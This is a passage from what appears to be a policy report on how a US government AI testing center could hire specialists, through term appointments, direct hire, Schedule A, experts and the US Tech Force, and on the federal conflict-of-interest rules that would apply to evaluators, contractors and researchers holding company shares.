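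NSF planned to make the cut largely by not renewing assignments. Its chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, said leaders had looked for skills that would support the administration's priorities and let other appointments lapse. An AI testing center that relied on borrowed specialists could lose most of them within two years if their assignments were not renewed.

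## Term appointments and other temporary federal jobs

A federal agency can give an engineer from an AI company a temporary federal job, although it cannot borrow that engineer under the IPA. Officials direct temporary employees' daily work, and most of these employees are allowed to perform inherently governmental functions. They are subject to federal pay limits and employee ethics rules.

Agencies mainly use four kinds of legal authority to hire. A *term appointment* is a federal job with a fixed end date, longer than one year. *Direct hire* is a shortened selection process for term or permanent jobs. *Schedule A* is a group of exceptions to competitive hiring. A separate statute lets agencies appoint *experts and consultants*. The table draws on federal regulations and on LawAI's comparison of hiring routes. The pay limits are for 2025, and the hiring delays don't include time for security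 clearances.

| Route | Who qualifies | Selection | Length | Pay limit | Permitted work | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term appointment | Anyone with the required skills | Open competition or direct hire | Over 1 year, up to 4; up to 10 in scientific and technical jobs | $195,200 | Any staff work | Months |
| Direct hire | Anyone with the required skills, in a shortage or critical occupation | Public notice, no ranking | Depends on the job; up to 4 years in CAISSI's notice | $195,200 in CAISSI's advertised range | Any staff work | Shorter than open competition |
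| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone with the required skills | Agency chooses | 30 days, plus 30 more if essential | $195,200 | Any work the agency critically needs | Days or weeks in a crisis |
| Schedule A, faculty | College and university faculty | Agency chooses | 130 working days a year | $195,200 | Scientific, professional or analytical work | Weeks to months |
| Schedule A, fellowships and industry exchange | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme | Up to 4 years | $195,200 | Depends on the programme | Weeks to months, longer for a new programme |
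| Experts and consultants | Anyone with recognised expertise | Agency chooses, after internal checks | 2 years if more than half-time; otherwise renewable indefinitely | About $163,000 | Advice and projects, but no regular staff work, supervision or final policy decisions | Can be short, but internal checks add time |

### Term appointments

An agency may make a term appointment only if it does not need the job permanently. *Temporary and Term Employment*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists project work, an unusually heavy workload and uncertain funding among the valid reasons. CAISI could cite uncertain funding, since about a third of its fiscal 2026 money came from a temporary loan.

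A term appointment can usually last up to four years, and an agency needs OPM's approval to exceed that. In December 2022 OPM raised the limit to ten years for scientific and technical jobs, including those in computing, mathematics, engineering, biology and the physical sciences. These categories cover most of the specialists CAISI needs. Agencies had made 36,688 appointments in the affected occupations over five fiscal years and extended more than a third of them beyond four years (Federal Times, *Temporary federal government STEM jobs can now last up to a decade*, 2022). OPM's spokesman said the change would help agencies hire employees instead of contractors for long projects (Government Executive, *The Biden Administration Will Allow Agencies to Appoint Some Employees*, 2022).

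A ten-year term would let the center keep a specialist much longer than an IPA assignment would, but the need for the position must still be temporary. A seven-year project to build chemistry tests would easily fit that rule, while routine testing of new models looks more like permanent work.

Agencies also have to choose the term limit at the start. Under the Interior Department's *Ten Year Term Appointing Authority for STEM Positions*, an office must make a new appointment to change a four-year term to a ten-year one.

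The first year of a term appointment is probationary, and the job ends automatically on its end date. Term employees do not gain *competitive status*, which lets career staff move to other federal jobs without competing against the public. A term employee who wants to stay in government usually has to apply again and compete with the public.

The same regulations contain three smaller options:

- A *temporary appointment* lasts up to a year, and the agency can extend it for one more. The supervisor must certify that the need is truly temporary.
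- Agencies can give students time-limited jobs up to grade GS-11. This could suit doctoral students, whom agencies cannot borrow under the IPA.
- OPM can let an agency skip open competition when qualified people are too rare for it to work. An agency could try this for specialists in both AI and biology.

### Direct hire at CAISSI

For most federal jobs, an agency must rate applicants and give preference to veterans. OPM can lift these requirements if there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. It has done so for technical AI jobs through 2028, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump.

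CAISI used direct hire to recruit for its Frontier Assessment team, citing a severe shortage of candidates in the vacancy notice. NIST's personnel office checks each two-page résumé against the minimum requirements, then sends all qualified applicants to the hiring official without ranking them. Applicants need at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, and a degree cannot replace it.

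The center can extend the appointment up to four years without a new competition, although jobs in this computing category are eligible for ten-year terms. It may also require a one-year trial period. The job ends after that period unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them serves the public interest.

Direct hire shortens selection, but the center still has to advertise the job, and the new employee must still pass a drug test and file a financial disclosure.

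It also does not address pay. Mahmood considers attracting good candidates harder than selecting them, and puts the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Agencies can offer bonuses, but total pay for employees on the general scale cannot normally exceed $250,600. OPM could allow more by approving "critical position pay" for particular AI jobs.

### Schedule A

OPM grants Schedule A exceptions for jobs that agencies cannot practically fill by examining applicants in the usual way. The exceptions do not cover confidential or policy-determining jobs. LawAI identifies four Schedule A exceptions that agencies could use to hire AI specialists.

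The critical-need exception is the quickest hiring route. An agency can appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment once for another 30, but nobody may serve under the exception for more than 60 days in a 12-month period. That would cover one pre-release evaluation, since the June 2026 executive order gives the government at most 30 days of early access to a model. For a classified test, though, the specialist would need to have a clearance already.

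The faculty exception lets a professor work up to 130 days a year in a scientific, professional or analytical job. Unlike an IPA assignment, it does not require an agreement with the university. A biologist could teach in the autumn and spring and test models in the summer, if the university allowed outside work. The exception does not cover nonprofit researchers.

Another exception covers technical experts whom an agency consults from time to time. If they work fewer than 1,040 hours a year, about half of a full-time schedule, the agency can keep renewing their appointments. LawAI notes that these experts may do the same work as regular staff, which the separate statute on experts and consultants does not allow.

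The last exception covers fellowships and exchanges with industry. Agencies can use it to bring in company employees for up to four years, but they must first set up a programme. The US Tech Force, the government's largest current effort to recruit technologists, uses this exception.

Schedule A hiring usually takes weeks or months, but LawAI thinks an agency might complete a critical-need appointment in days or a couple of weeks. The agency must pay the whole salary because Schedule A has no equivalent of the IPA's cost-sharing.

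OPM could create a Schedule A exception specifically for AI evaluators without new legislation. An existing exception allows agencies to hire non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available, but CAISI requires all its employees to be citizens.

### Experts and consultants

Agencies can appoint outside experts and consultants under section 3109 of title 5 of the U.S. Code if Congress has given them permission, as it regularly has for the Commerce Department. An *expert* is someone whom others in the field regard as an authority. A *consultant* offers valuable advice based on broad knowledge or experience. The person's employer does not matter, so agencies can use this route to appoint independent researchers or staff of Anthropic or Google.

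The restrictions are on the work. Experts and consultants may lead the projects they were hired for, but they may not:

- do work that the agency's regular employees perform;
- fill in during staff shortages;
- supervise federal employees;
- make final decisions on substantive policy or otherwise act as part of the agency's chain of command.

The first two restrictions would be awkward for CAISSI, because testing models is its regular work and its main problem is a shortage of testers. It could probably appoint a toxicologist to judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory, if nobody on staff had that skill, but it could not appoint a hacker just because the Cyber team was short-staffed.

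An expert who works more than half-time (1,040 hours a year) can serve for up to two years in total, unless OPM grants an exception. Someone who works half-time or less can receive one-year appointments repeatedly, and an agency can appoint a person with no regular schedule indefinitely. This would let the center keep a few specialists on call.

Experts can waive their pay, which cannot exceed the top base rate of the General Schedule, about $163,000 a year in 2025. LawAI notes that an outside employer may keep paying an unpaid expert's normal salary, so the government could have a frontier researcher at almost no cost. But an AI company could then be paying someone inside the office that tests its models. Unpaid experts remain subject to most federal ethics rules.

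### Volunteers and the FTC's unpaid experts

The Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from accepting volunteer services, so an AI researcher who offers to test models for the government free of charge cannot simply start work. Congress wanted to stop agencies from exceeding their budgets by taking unpaid help that might later lead to claims for payment.

LawAI lists four exceptions that apply across the government:

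- emergencies that threaten life or property;
- student volunteers;
- assistants to employees with disabilities;
- unpaid experts and consultants.

Congress has also given some agencies separate permission to accept volunteers. In an emergency, an agency might accept free help to stop an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but routine pre-release testing of a model would almost certainly not qualify as an emergency. The student exception is in active use, and in December 2025 OPM (2025) announced a student volunteer programme called "Semester of Service".

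For an established researcher, the usual route would be an unpaid expert appointment, which restricts the regular staff work they can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, used this route more often from 2021. It had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021, compared with two in fiscal 2019 and 2020.

The FTC's inspector general audited the arrangement in 2022. According to LawAI, the auditors found that the agency had no documented process, formal or informal, for identifying and recruiting candidates. They recommended standard hiring policies and a written agreement with each expert setting out the expert's role and responsibilities. FTC managers promised to finish a manual explaining which activities were allowed.

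A written agreement matters most when the restrictions depend on what other people in the office do. Without one, neither the expert nor a later auditor can easily tell where advice ended and staff work began. The lack of a recruitment process is a separate problem, because if officials find unpaid experts through personal contacts, the experts may all come from the same few companies or share the same views. Nobody outside the office will know who else could have served. CAISSI could avoid this by advertising for experts, though the law does not require it.

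Federal regulations require agencies to check that expert appointments stay within the legal limits, and LawAI expects those checks to cause delays if an agency tries to appoint many experts at once.

### Special government employees

A special government employee is a federal employee whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. This is a legal status, not a hiring route, so an agency first appoints the person through another authority, such as Schedule A or the expert statute, and then decides whether the status applies. Special government employees face somewhat looser ethics rules, including on outside pay.

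Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that the government could use outside experts who kept their private jobs, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Most of them serve on federal boards. Between 2005 and 2014, an average of about 2,000 a year did other work, according to GAO figures that LawAI cites. Agencies face no limit on how many special government employees they can designate.

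The 130-day limit applies to the number of days the agency expects the person to work, which it must estimate in good faith before the person starts. Suppose CAISI appoints a cryptographer for an expected 100 days, but urgent tests increase this to 160. The cryptographer keeps the status until the 365 days are over. The agency must then make a new estimate, and if it expects another 160 days of work, it must treat the cryptographer as a regular employee.

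This rule protects people from a sudden change in their legal duties, but exceeding the limit therefore has no immediate consequence. The main safeguard is an honest first estimate. Public Citizen argues that the Trump administration has stretched the category "well past the breaking point" and supports a 2025 bill to tighten it.

A critical-need appointment of up to 60 days falls well below the day limit for special government employees, and the cap on the faculty exception equals that limit. A full-time term employee works far too many days to qualify. Mahmood's proposal for a part-time technology reserve relies on special government employee status.

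### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technology specialists in agencies, mostly for two years. The administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Most recruits are early in their careers, and partner companies supply some of the managers.

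OPM wanted to hire all 1,000 by the end of March 2026, at salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Interest was high. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. But Alder (2026), in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, describes slow progress:

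| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| May | About 200 hired, of whom 10 had started work |
| June | About 60 had started work |
| 17 November | About 500 had started work |

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November that the programme was "going really well", and a spokesperson said it would reach its goal. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed lengthy onboarding procedures. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security programme for cloud software, wrote that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency then temporarily placed him on leave.

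The delays are partly due to the programme's design, in which OPM screens candidates centrally but the agencies decide whom to hire. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares this with the older Presidential Management Fellows programme, in which about half of the finalists over ten years never got a federal job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes considerable promise in recruiting for many agencies at once.

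The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, published its own rules in March 2026. Under its *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), fellows normally enter at GS-14 for up to two years, which the department can extend to four. Members of the public apply through the programme's website. Companies can also nominate candidates, who receive links to job notices that do not appear in public searches. All candidates take a standard technical test and go through a résumé review and interviews, and the department's bureaus then choose from shared lists.

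Tech Force mainly recruits software engineers, data engineers and product managers to modernise government systems. Commerce's rules also cover AI and cybersecurity work, so CAISI could probably use the programme to hire evaluators, though it would still have to pay their salaries. Direct hire might be faster because it avoids veterans' preference, which Commerce applies to Tech Force candidates.

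The fellowships' one budgetary advantage is that OPM can exempt them from an agency's limit on staff numbers. GAO found that such limits had pushed agencies towards contractors.

### Company managers on leave

OPM's partners include Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir, the defence company Anduril, and OpenAI and xAI, which develop frontier models. Scale AI, CAISI's benchmark partner, joined later. The companies offer training and mentoring, nominate employees and promise to consider former fellows for jobs.

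OPM also planned to recruit more than 100 managers from partner companies. The managers would take unpaid leave for a year or two and receive a federal salary while formally remaining company employees.

Technology companies often pay staff partly in *restricted stock units*, which turn into shares in stages as long as the person stays employed. The law bars federal employees from receiving outside pay for their government work, and it was unclear whether this covered shares that arrived during a fellowship. OPM considered it unworkable to make recruits give up the units, because nearly everyone it wanted from the private sector had them.

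In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that recruits could generally keep their company stock units. The department reasoned that the units were not payment for government service, because the company had awarded them for earlier work, under its normal pay practices, and would treat employees on other kinds of leave the same way.

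The opinion assumes that recruits will stay out of any matter affecting their company, work on separate technology projects at GS-14 level and have no policymaking role. It does not cover executives' pay packages or start-up shares. The department advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary share awards, and warned that giving employees on leave for government service better benefits than others on comparable leave could cause problems.

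OPM had told the department that the typical recruit was young and relatively inexperienced. But an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably apply mainly to the 100-plus managers. Managers are more likely to have unusual pay packages and more influence over decisions, so the department's reasoning may fit them less well.

### Objections to the Tech Force

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the arrangement would have been a "no-go" there. He objected to people advising the government on AI while holding AI shares, and doubted that recusal would be easy. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked whether company staff would serve the public or steer decisions in their employers' favor. She thought they should leave their company jobs first.

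Kupor promised safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reported that OPM would not let former private-sector staff make purchasing decisions. Commerce requires a detailed review of the duties of every candidate a company nominates. Its fellows may not work on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's.

Such safeguards would be easier to apply in most agencies than at CAISSI. An OpenAI engineer who modernises a farm-loan system will seldom make decisions that affect OpenAI. If the same engineer tested frontier models, staying out of tests of OpenAI's products might not be enough, because a poor result for Anthropic or Google could also help OpenAI. CAISSI might have to restrict the engineer to work such as building general testing software, which would waste some of the engineer's expertise.

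In August 2026, CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) alleged that Kupor's shares in Robinhood, a trading company and Tech Force partner, created a conflict of interest, and it asked OPM's inspector general to investigate. Kupor had promoted the partnership in December 2025, and in June 2026 he reported selling Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. An OPM spokesperson said the ethics review during his confirmation had not required him to sell them, because OPM had no financial relationship with the company.

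CREW also warned of a revolving door between government and the partner companies. Even a fellow who has never worked for an AI company may hope to join one afterwards, and the programme advertises that path. At a testing center, that hope could make a young evaluator reluctant to publish a harsh finding about a possible future employer.

A new House bill would make it easier for fellows to stay in government. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service. Under Commerce's current rules, a fellowship gives no right to further federal employment, so a fellow who wants a permanent job must find one another way.

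## Conflict-of-interest rules for each kind of worker

Specialists who take a federal job, even for a few weeks, come under criminal laws on financial interests, outside pay and later dealings with the government. Those laws do not cover a contractor's staff, even when those staff run the same tests in the same office. The rules were not written for AI evaluation, so ethics officials have to reason from older cases, such as drug reviews and research grants.

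### Work that affects an employee's finances

The central rule is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Federal employees may not take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that they know will have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances. A violation can lead to a year in prison, or five years if it is wilful. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains the terms:

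- A *particular matter* focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. A test of one company's model would therefore qualify, and so would a standard for the few frontier developers.
- *Personal and substantial* participation includes giving advice, investigating and directly supervising a subordinate's work on the matter. A tester cannot escape the rule by leaving the decision to a superior. But a personnel specialist may tell investigators how many people they can hire, even if she owns $20,000 of stock in the company under investigation.
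- An effect is *direct and predictable* if the causal link is close and there is a real possibility of gain or loss. The amount does not matter.

Workers who own shares in a company must stay out of any matter that would affect its finances, even if the share price would not move, according to *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), a series of guides from the Office of Government Ethics, which writes the executive branch's ethics rules. This interpretation matters most for very large companies, because a single test will seldom move their share price.

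A test by the Commerce Department's AI center less clearly has a direct effect on a developer, because the center cannot restrict a model and companies take part by choice. But a bad result could lead the developer to delay a release or another department to impose controls. An employee who relied on a lenient reading of the rule could face prosecution if that reading turned out to be wrong, so an ethics official would probably treat every pre-release test as covered.

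### Spouses, employers and job offers

Section 208 treats the financial interests of certain people and organisations as the employee's own: a spouse, a minor child, a general business partner, an organisation that the employee works for or helps to run, and a prospective employer with whom the employee is negotiating or has an arrangement.

If a tester's spouse works at an AI company and holds its shares or stock units, the tester must treat those holdings as their own. If the spouse receives only a salary, section 208 bars the tester only from work that could affect the spouse's job, pay or benefits, according to the Office of Government Ethics. If the spouse also receives a bonus tied to the company's profits, the wider ban that applies to shares applies again.

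Under the ethics rules as they stood in August 2026, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, an employee's duty to step aside begins when they start seeking work, before any formal job negotiation. A tester who sends Google a résumé should stop testing Google's models. The duty normally ends if two months pass and the company shows no interest.

Agencies learn about most of these interests from the financial disclosure forms that many new employees file. In July 2026 the ethics office exempted some career staff from reporting requirements, according to its page *Public Participation Opportunities*. The exemption concerns Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees with influence over policy. Section 208 still applies to these employees, but agencies may have less information to help them spot conflicts.

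### Outside pay

Section 209 bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work. An AI company therefore cannot supplement the salary of a former engineer who now works at the center. The ban does not cover special government employees or people who serve without federal pay, so an unpaid expert can keep drawing a company salary.

Stock causes more difficulty than salary because companies usually hand it over in stages, a process called *vesting*. A company may offer to speed up vesting so that a recruit can sell all their stock before starting. The Office of Government Ethics tells officials to check whether the company has an existing plan that treats people entering government no better than others who leave. An employee who receives a special payment worth more than $10,000 may also have to stay out of matters involving the company for two years.

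The Justice Department's March 2026 opinion on the Tech Force allows most recruits on leave from a company to keep receiving their ordinary stock units. That resolves the problem of outside pay, but section 208 still bars recruits who hold those units from working on matters that affect the company.

### Recent employers

An engineer who has sold all their shares in a former employer may still feel loyal to former colleagues. Under the impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, employees have a *covered relationship* with a company for one year after leaving it. During that year, they should not work on a matter in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. Breaking this rule is a disciplinary matter, not a crime.

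The rule can apply where section 208 does not. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an Environmental Protection Agency engineer checks whether a former employer follows waste rules. The company owes him a pension of $500 a month, but the inspection will not affect its ability to pay, so he has no financial conflict. He must still consider whether a reasonable person would trust him to be fair.

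The impartiality rule covers only matters with specific parties. In an example in the text on CustomsMobile, a Labor Department employee may help draft a safety law for all employers of five or more people, even though her spouse works for a corporation that the law would affect. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer with no remaining financial interest in the company could help write an industry-wide testing standard in their first month on the job.

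The one-year wait is a problem for a small testing center because the engineer knows the old company's models best just after leaving. The agency can authorize the employee to start the work sooner if its need for the employee outweighs the concern about fairness. President Biden's ethics pledge required political appointees to wait two years, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that established the pledge.

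### Companies' secrets

Evaluators see information that developers have not published, such as a model's new abilities and the weak points in its safeguards. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties include up to a year in prison and losing their job. Ethics rules also bar employees from using nonpublic information for private gain, for example by trading shares based on an unpublished test result.

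The act refers to people who are federal employees, so it may not cover those who have left. An agency can reduce that risk with a nondisclosure agreement, and the general federal law against stealing trade secrets applies to everyone.

Recruits usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements with former employers. A former Anthropic researcher, for example, could use general skill in drawing out a model's abilities but might have to keep Anthropic's unpublished training methods confidential.

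### Limits after leaving

Section 207 does not stop a federal tester from taking a job at an AI company the next day. It restricts what the tester may say to the government on the company's behalf. The concern, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Post-Government Employment*, is that former employees could make unfair use of their government jobs. The main limits are:

- a permanent ban on trying to influence officials, for someone else, in a matter with specific parties that the person worked on personally and substantially;
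- a two-year ban on doing so in matters that were under the person's official responsibility during their last year;
- a one-year ban on senior officials' seeking official action from their former agency on any matter.

A tester who finds a serious flaw in a company's model and then joins the company may help fix the flaw, but may not call the center to argue that the finding was wrong. An exception lets former employees supply purely scientific or technical information under procedures that the agency accepts, so the tester might be able to explain how the repaired model works.

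The permanent ban applies even after a very short appointment, and LawAI warns that such restrictions could interfere with an expert's work long afterward. The burden is lighter for someone who returns to research than for someone whose job is to negotiate with the government about testing.

### Ways to resolve a conflict

The simplest remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. The employee should tell whoever assigns their work, but the rules usually do not require a written statement. Recusal works well when conflicts are rare. If it would keep an employee from doing a large part of the job, the agency can order them to sell the investment causing the conflict.

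Selling assets can produce a large tax bill. An employee who must sell to comply with the ethics rules can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a *certificate of divestiture*, which defers tax on the gain if the employee reinvests the proceeds in Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The employee must have the certificate before selling. Special government employees cannot get one, and LawAI found that their short service already makes selling unappealing.

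Employees may keep some small or indirect investments. They may hold any amount in a diversified mutual fund, even if the fund owns AI companies, and up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on a single sector. They may also hold publicly traded shares in individual companies up to set limits, but they may not hold any shares in a company that has not yet listed on a stock exchange.

The last remedy is a waiver under section 208(b)(1). The official who appoints an employee can permit work on a matter after finding that the employee's financial interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the employee's service. The waiver must be in writing, describe the interest and come before the work begins. The official may consider the value of the holding, its share of the employee's wealth and the importance of the employee's role, but not the employee's good character.

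Members of federal advisory committees can qualify for a separate waiver under an easier test, because the agency may weigh its need for the person against the conflict. A committee advising on AI standards could therefore include an expert whom the center could not use as a tester.

### David Sacks's waivers

The best-known AI waiver went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump chose in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served without pay as a special government employee and kept his private job. In March 2025 the White House gave him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the New York Times report *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), the waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields, and that the rest were too small to influence his service.

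Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, including at least $85 million of his own. But he kept hundreds of technology investments, and critics told The Public's Radio that the waivers gave him "carte blanche" to shape policy.

The waiver test can favour rich investors. A $1 million stake is 0.5% of a $200 million fortune but could be most of a young researcher's savings, so an official can reasonably find that the investor would barely notice a loss. Yet both people would gain the same amount from the same decision, and an investor with hundreds of small stakes may have a large interest in the industry as a whole.

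In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, a senator objected that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside government could verify the waiver's claims. Agencies are supposed to consult the Office of Government Ethics about waivers when practicable, but the office cannot veto them. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the cryptocurrency waiver, according to The Lever. He announced a new nominee in June 2026, according to the office.

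The cryptocurrency waiver, which The Lever quoted, covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning policies for the industry and not decisions about a named company. A waiver with the same scope would let a federal tester draft standards for AI developers but not test a particular developer's model.

Sacks's status as a special government employee was also disputed. Senator Warren's office (2025) asked him that September how many days he had worked, because such employees are supposed to be temporary. He has since said he no longer holds that status, according to AI Directory, a technology website.

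### A researcher with shares in a newly listed company

Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI company that has just gone public and takes a term appointment at the Commerce Department's testing center. At $100 a share, their 4,000 vested shares are worth $400,000 and their 6,000 unvested stock units are worth $600,000.

The researcher usually loses the unvested stock units on resigning, which ends any conflict they created. If the company lets the researcher keep them, the small-holding exemptions do not apply, because the Office of Government Ethics does not count stock units as securities. A researcher who kept even one unit worth $100 would need a waiver to take part in tests of the company's models.

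Assume that the units lapse. The number of shares the researcher may keep then depends on the work:

| Work | Limit on publicly traded shares | Most shares at $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the old company's model | $15,000 in all affected companies | 150 |
| Testing a rival's model, if the test would directly affect the old company | $25,000 in all affected companies | 250 |
| Drafting a standard for frontier developers | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies | 250 |

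Shares that belong to a spouse or minor child count towards these limits. The $15,000 limit was $5,000 until the ethics office raised it in its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). The office's August 2026 list of rule changes shows no later increase, so the limit appears to be unchanged.

With 4,000 shares, the researcher may not test the old company's model or help write the standard. Whether the researcher may test a rival's model is less clear. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a committee reviewing a new lung cancer drug. One member owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug. Approval would cut that company's sales, so the member has a conflict, but may take part because the holding is below the $25,000 limit. A member with $30,000 would have to step aside.

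The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. They compete with one another too, but there are several frontier developers, so a poor result for one would not necessarily send its customers to the researcher's old company. The center's tests also do not decide whether a model can be sold. A routine test of a rival's published model might have too uncertain an effect on the old company to count as a conflict. If the result could lead to export controls on the rival's best model, the researcher should probably not take part.

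Selling 3,850 shares would leave the researcher with 150, worth exactly $15,000. If the price then rose to $101, they would be worth $15,150, and the researcher would have to sell two more or step aside. Selling all 4,000 would be safer. If the shares were worth $40 when they vested, selling them all at $100 would produce a gain of $240,000. At a 15% tax rate, a certificate of divestiture would defer $36,000 in federal tax.

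The researcher may not be able to sell immediately, because newly listed companies often bar their staff from selling shares for several months. Until that period ends, the only options are recusal or a waiver.

Even after selling all their holdings, the researcher would need permission under the impartiality rule to test their former employer's models during the first year. They could test rivals' models immediately.

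### A researcher on leave

However, if the researcher takes leave from the company and keeps a right to return, the company's financial interests count as their own, even if the researcher owns no shares. This is because the Office of Government Ethics treated a leave agreement as an arrangement for future employment in *Right of Re-Employment as a Financial Interest under 18 U.S.C. § 208* (1979).

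The small-holding limits do not help the researcher, because they apply to securities and not to jobs. The researcher must stay out of tests of the company's models, and out of any standards or tests of a rival that would directly affect the company. Selling stock would not remove the conflict, so the researcher would need a waiver or would have to give up the right to return. The impartiality rule's one-year period would begin only when the researcher stopped being the company's employee.

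The rules are somewhat looser for academics. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a professor on leave may work on a general rule that affects their university along with many others, but may not help design a grant programme if only two or three universities, including their own, could realistically win the grants. This exemption applies more clearly to an appointed IPA assignee on leave than to a detailee, who formally still works for the university.

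A university's ties to an AI company do not always disqualify its staff. The same regulations give the example of a researcher whose university is developing a dialysis device with a medical company. The researcher may not review the dialysis device, but may review the company's heart device if the decision will not affect the dialysis contract. Likewise, a professor could test a developer's model while the developer funds unrelated research elsewhere in the university, but should not run the test if it might affect that funding.

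### How the hiring route changes the rules

Section 208 applies in full to special government employees, despite their reputation for working under loose ethics rules. Their main advantage is that outside employers can keep paying them. The main federal ethics laws also cover IPA detailees.

| Rule | Regular employee | Special government employee | IPA assignee | Contractor's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
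| Financial conflicts (section 208) | Applies | Applies, with extra exceptions for advisory committees | Applies, and the lender's interests count | Does not apply |
| Outside pay (section 209) | Banned | Permitted | The lender may pay a detailee's salary | Does not apply, as the firm pays |
| Recent employer (impartiality rule) | One year | One year | Covers the lender throughout the assignment | Does not apply |
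| Contact after leaving (section 207) | Applies | Applies, but the senior officials' ban requires at least 60 days of service in the last year | Applies | Does not apply |
| Tax deferral on forced sales | Available | Not available | Available | Not available |
| Companies' secrets | Trade Secrets Act | Trade Secrets Act | Trade Secrets Act | Mainly contract terms and general trade-secret law |

### Contractors' business interests

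For contractors, procurement law puts most of the responsibility on the firm and the contracting officer. An *organisational conflict of interest* arises when a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The usual categories would apply to AI evaluation as follows:

- *Impaired objectivity*: a firm tests a model made by one of its customers.
- *Biased ground rules*: a firm writes the government's benchmark and then sells training services that help models pass it.
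- *Unequal access to information*: a firm sees a rival's confidential test data and uses it to win other work.

The contracting officer must look for such conflicts before awarding a contract and deal with any serious ones. A firm that works for one developer could, for example, hand all testing of that developer's models to a subcontractor. The agency can also exclude the firm from certain later contracts. If none of this is practical, a senior official can waive the rule in the government's interest.

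These rules are much narrower than section 208. They carry no criminal penalty of their own, and they apply to the firm's business interests, not to its testers' investments. A losing bidder can file a protest against an award, but GAO expects hard facts rather than mere suspicion.

### Contractors' personal investments

In January 2008 GAO told Congress that defence contractors' employees did not have to follow the laws that prevent personal conflicts of interest among federal employees. The Defense Department had no general requirement for its offices to guard against such conflicts among contractors' employees. Officials from 52 major weapons programmes had reported that more than 45% of their programme office staff came from outside the department.

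Congress responded later that year by ordering a government-wide policy, but only for contractor staff who help with purchasing. The resulting FAR rules, from 2011, cover people who, for example, plan purchases, evaluate bids or assess other contractors' performance. Their employers must collect information about their financial interests, keep them away from work that poses a conflict and report violations to the contracting officer.

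Most AI testers do not help the government buy anything, so these rules would seldom apply to them. If the researcher with 4,000 shares joined a testing contractor instead of the center, neither section 208 nor the FAR's personal conflict rules would normally stop them from testing their old company's next model, so the agency would have to write a ban into the contract. The FAR rules could cover a reviewer who evaluated another contractor's AI tests on the government's behalf, since assessing a contractor's work is part of managing a purchase.

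### The contractor rules in the FAR rewrite

The future wording of both sets of contractor rules is uncertain. In January 2025, the FAR Council proposed fuller rules on organisational conflicts, after a 2022 statute required it to define the main types of conflict and give examples. President Trump's rewrite of the regulation, which began later, aims instead to cut it back largely to what statutes require.

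Congress has required rules on both subjects, so the council probably cannot abolish either set on its own, but it could shorten them or leave more to contracting officers' judgment. Until the formal rulemaking ends, the center must follow the Commerce Department's class deviations, which may differ from the published FAR. Even if the rewritten rules kept everything Congress requires, most contract AI testers could still own shares in the companies they test, because the personal conflict statute covers only work connected with purchasing.

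## Evidence on capture by industry and by political superiors

Conflict-of-interest laws are based on the assumption that people judge a company more leniently when they own its shares or hope to work there. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on patent examiners, securities lawyers, bank examiners and pollution auditors, with mixed results. No one appears to have tested it on AI evaluators.

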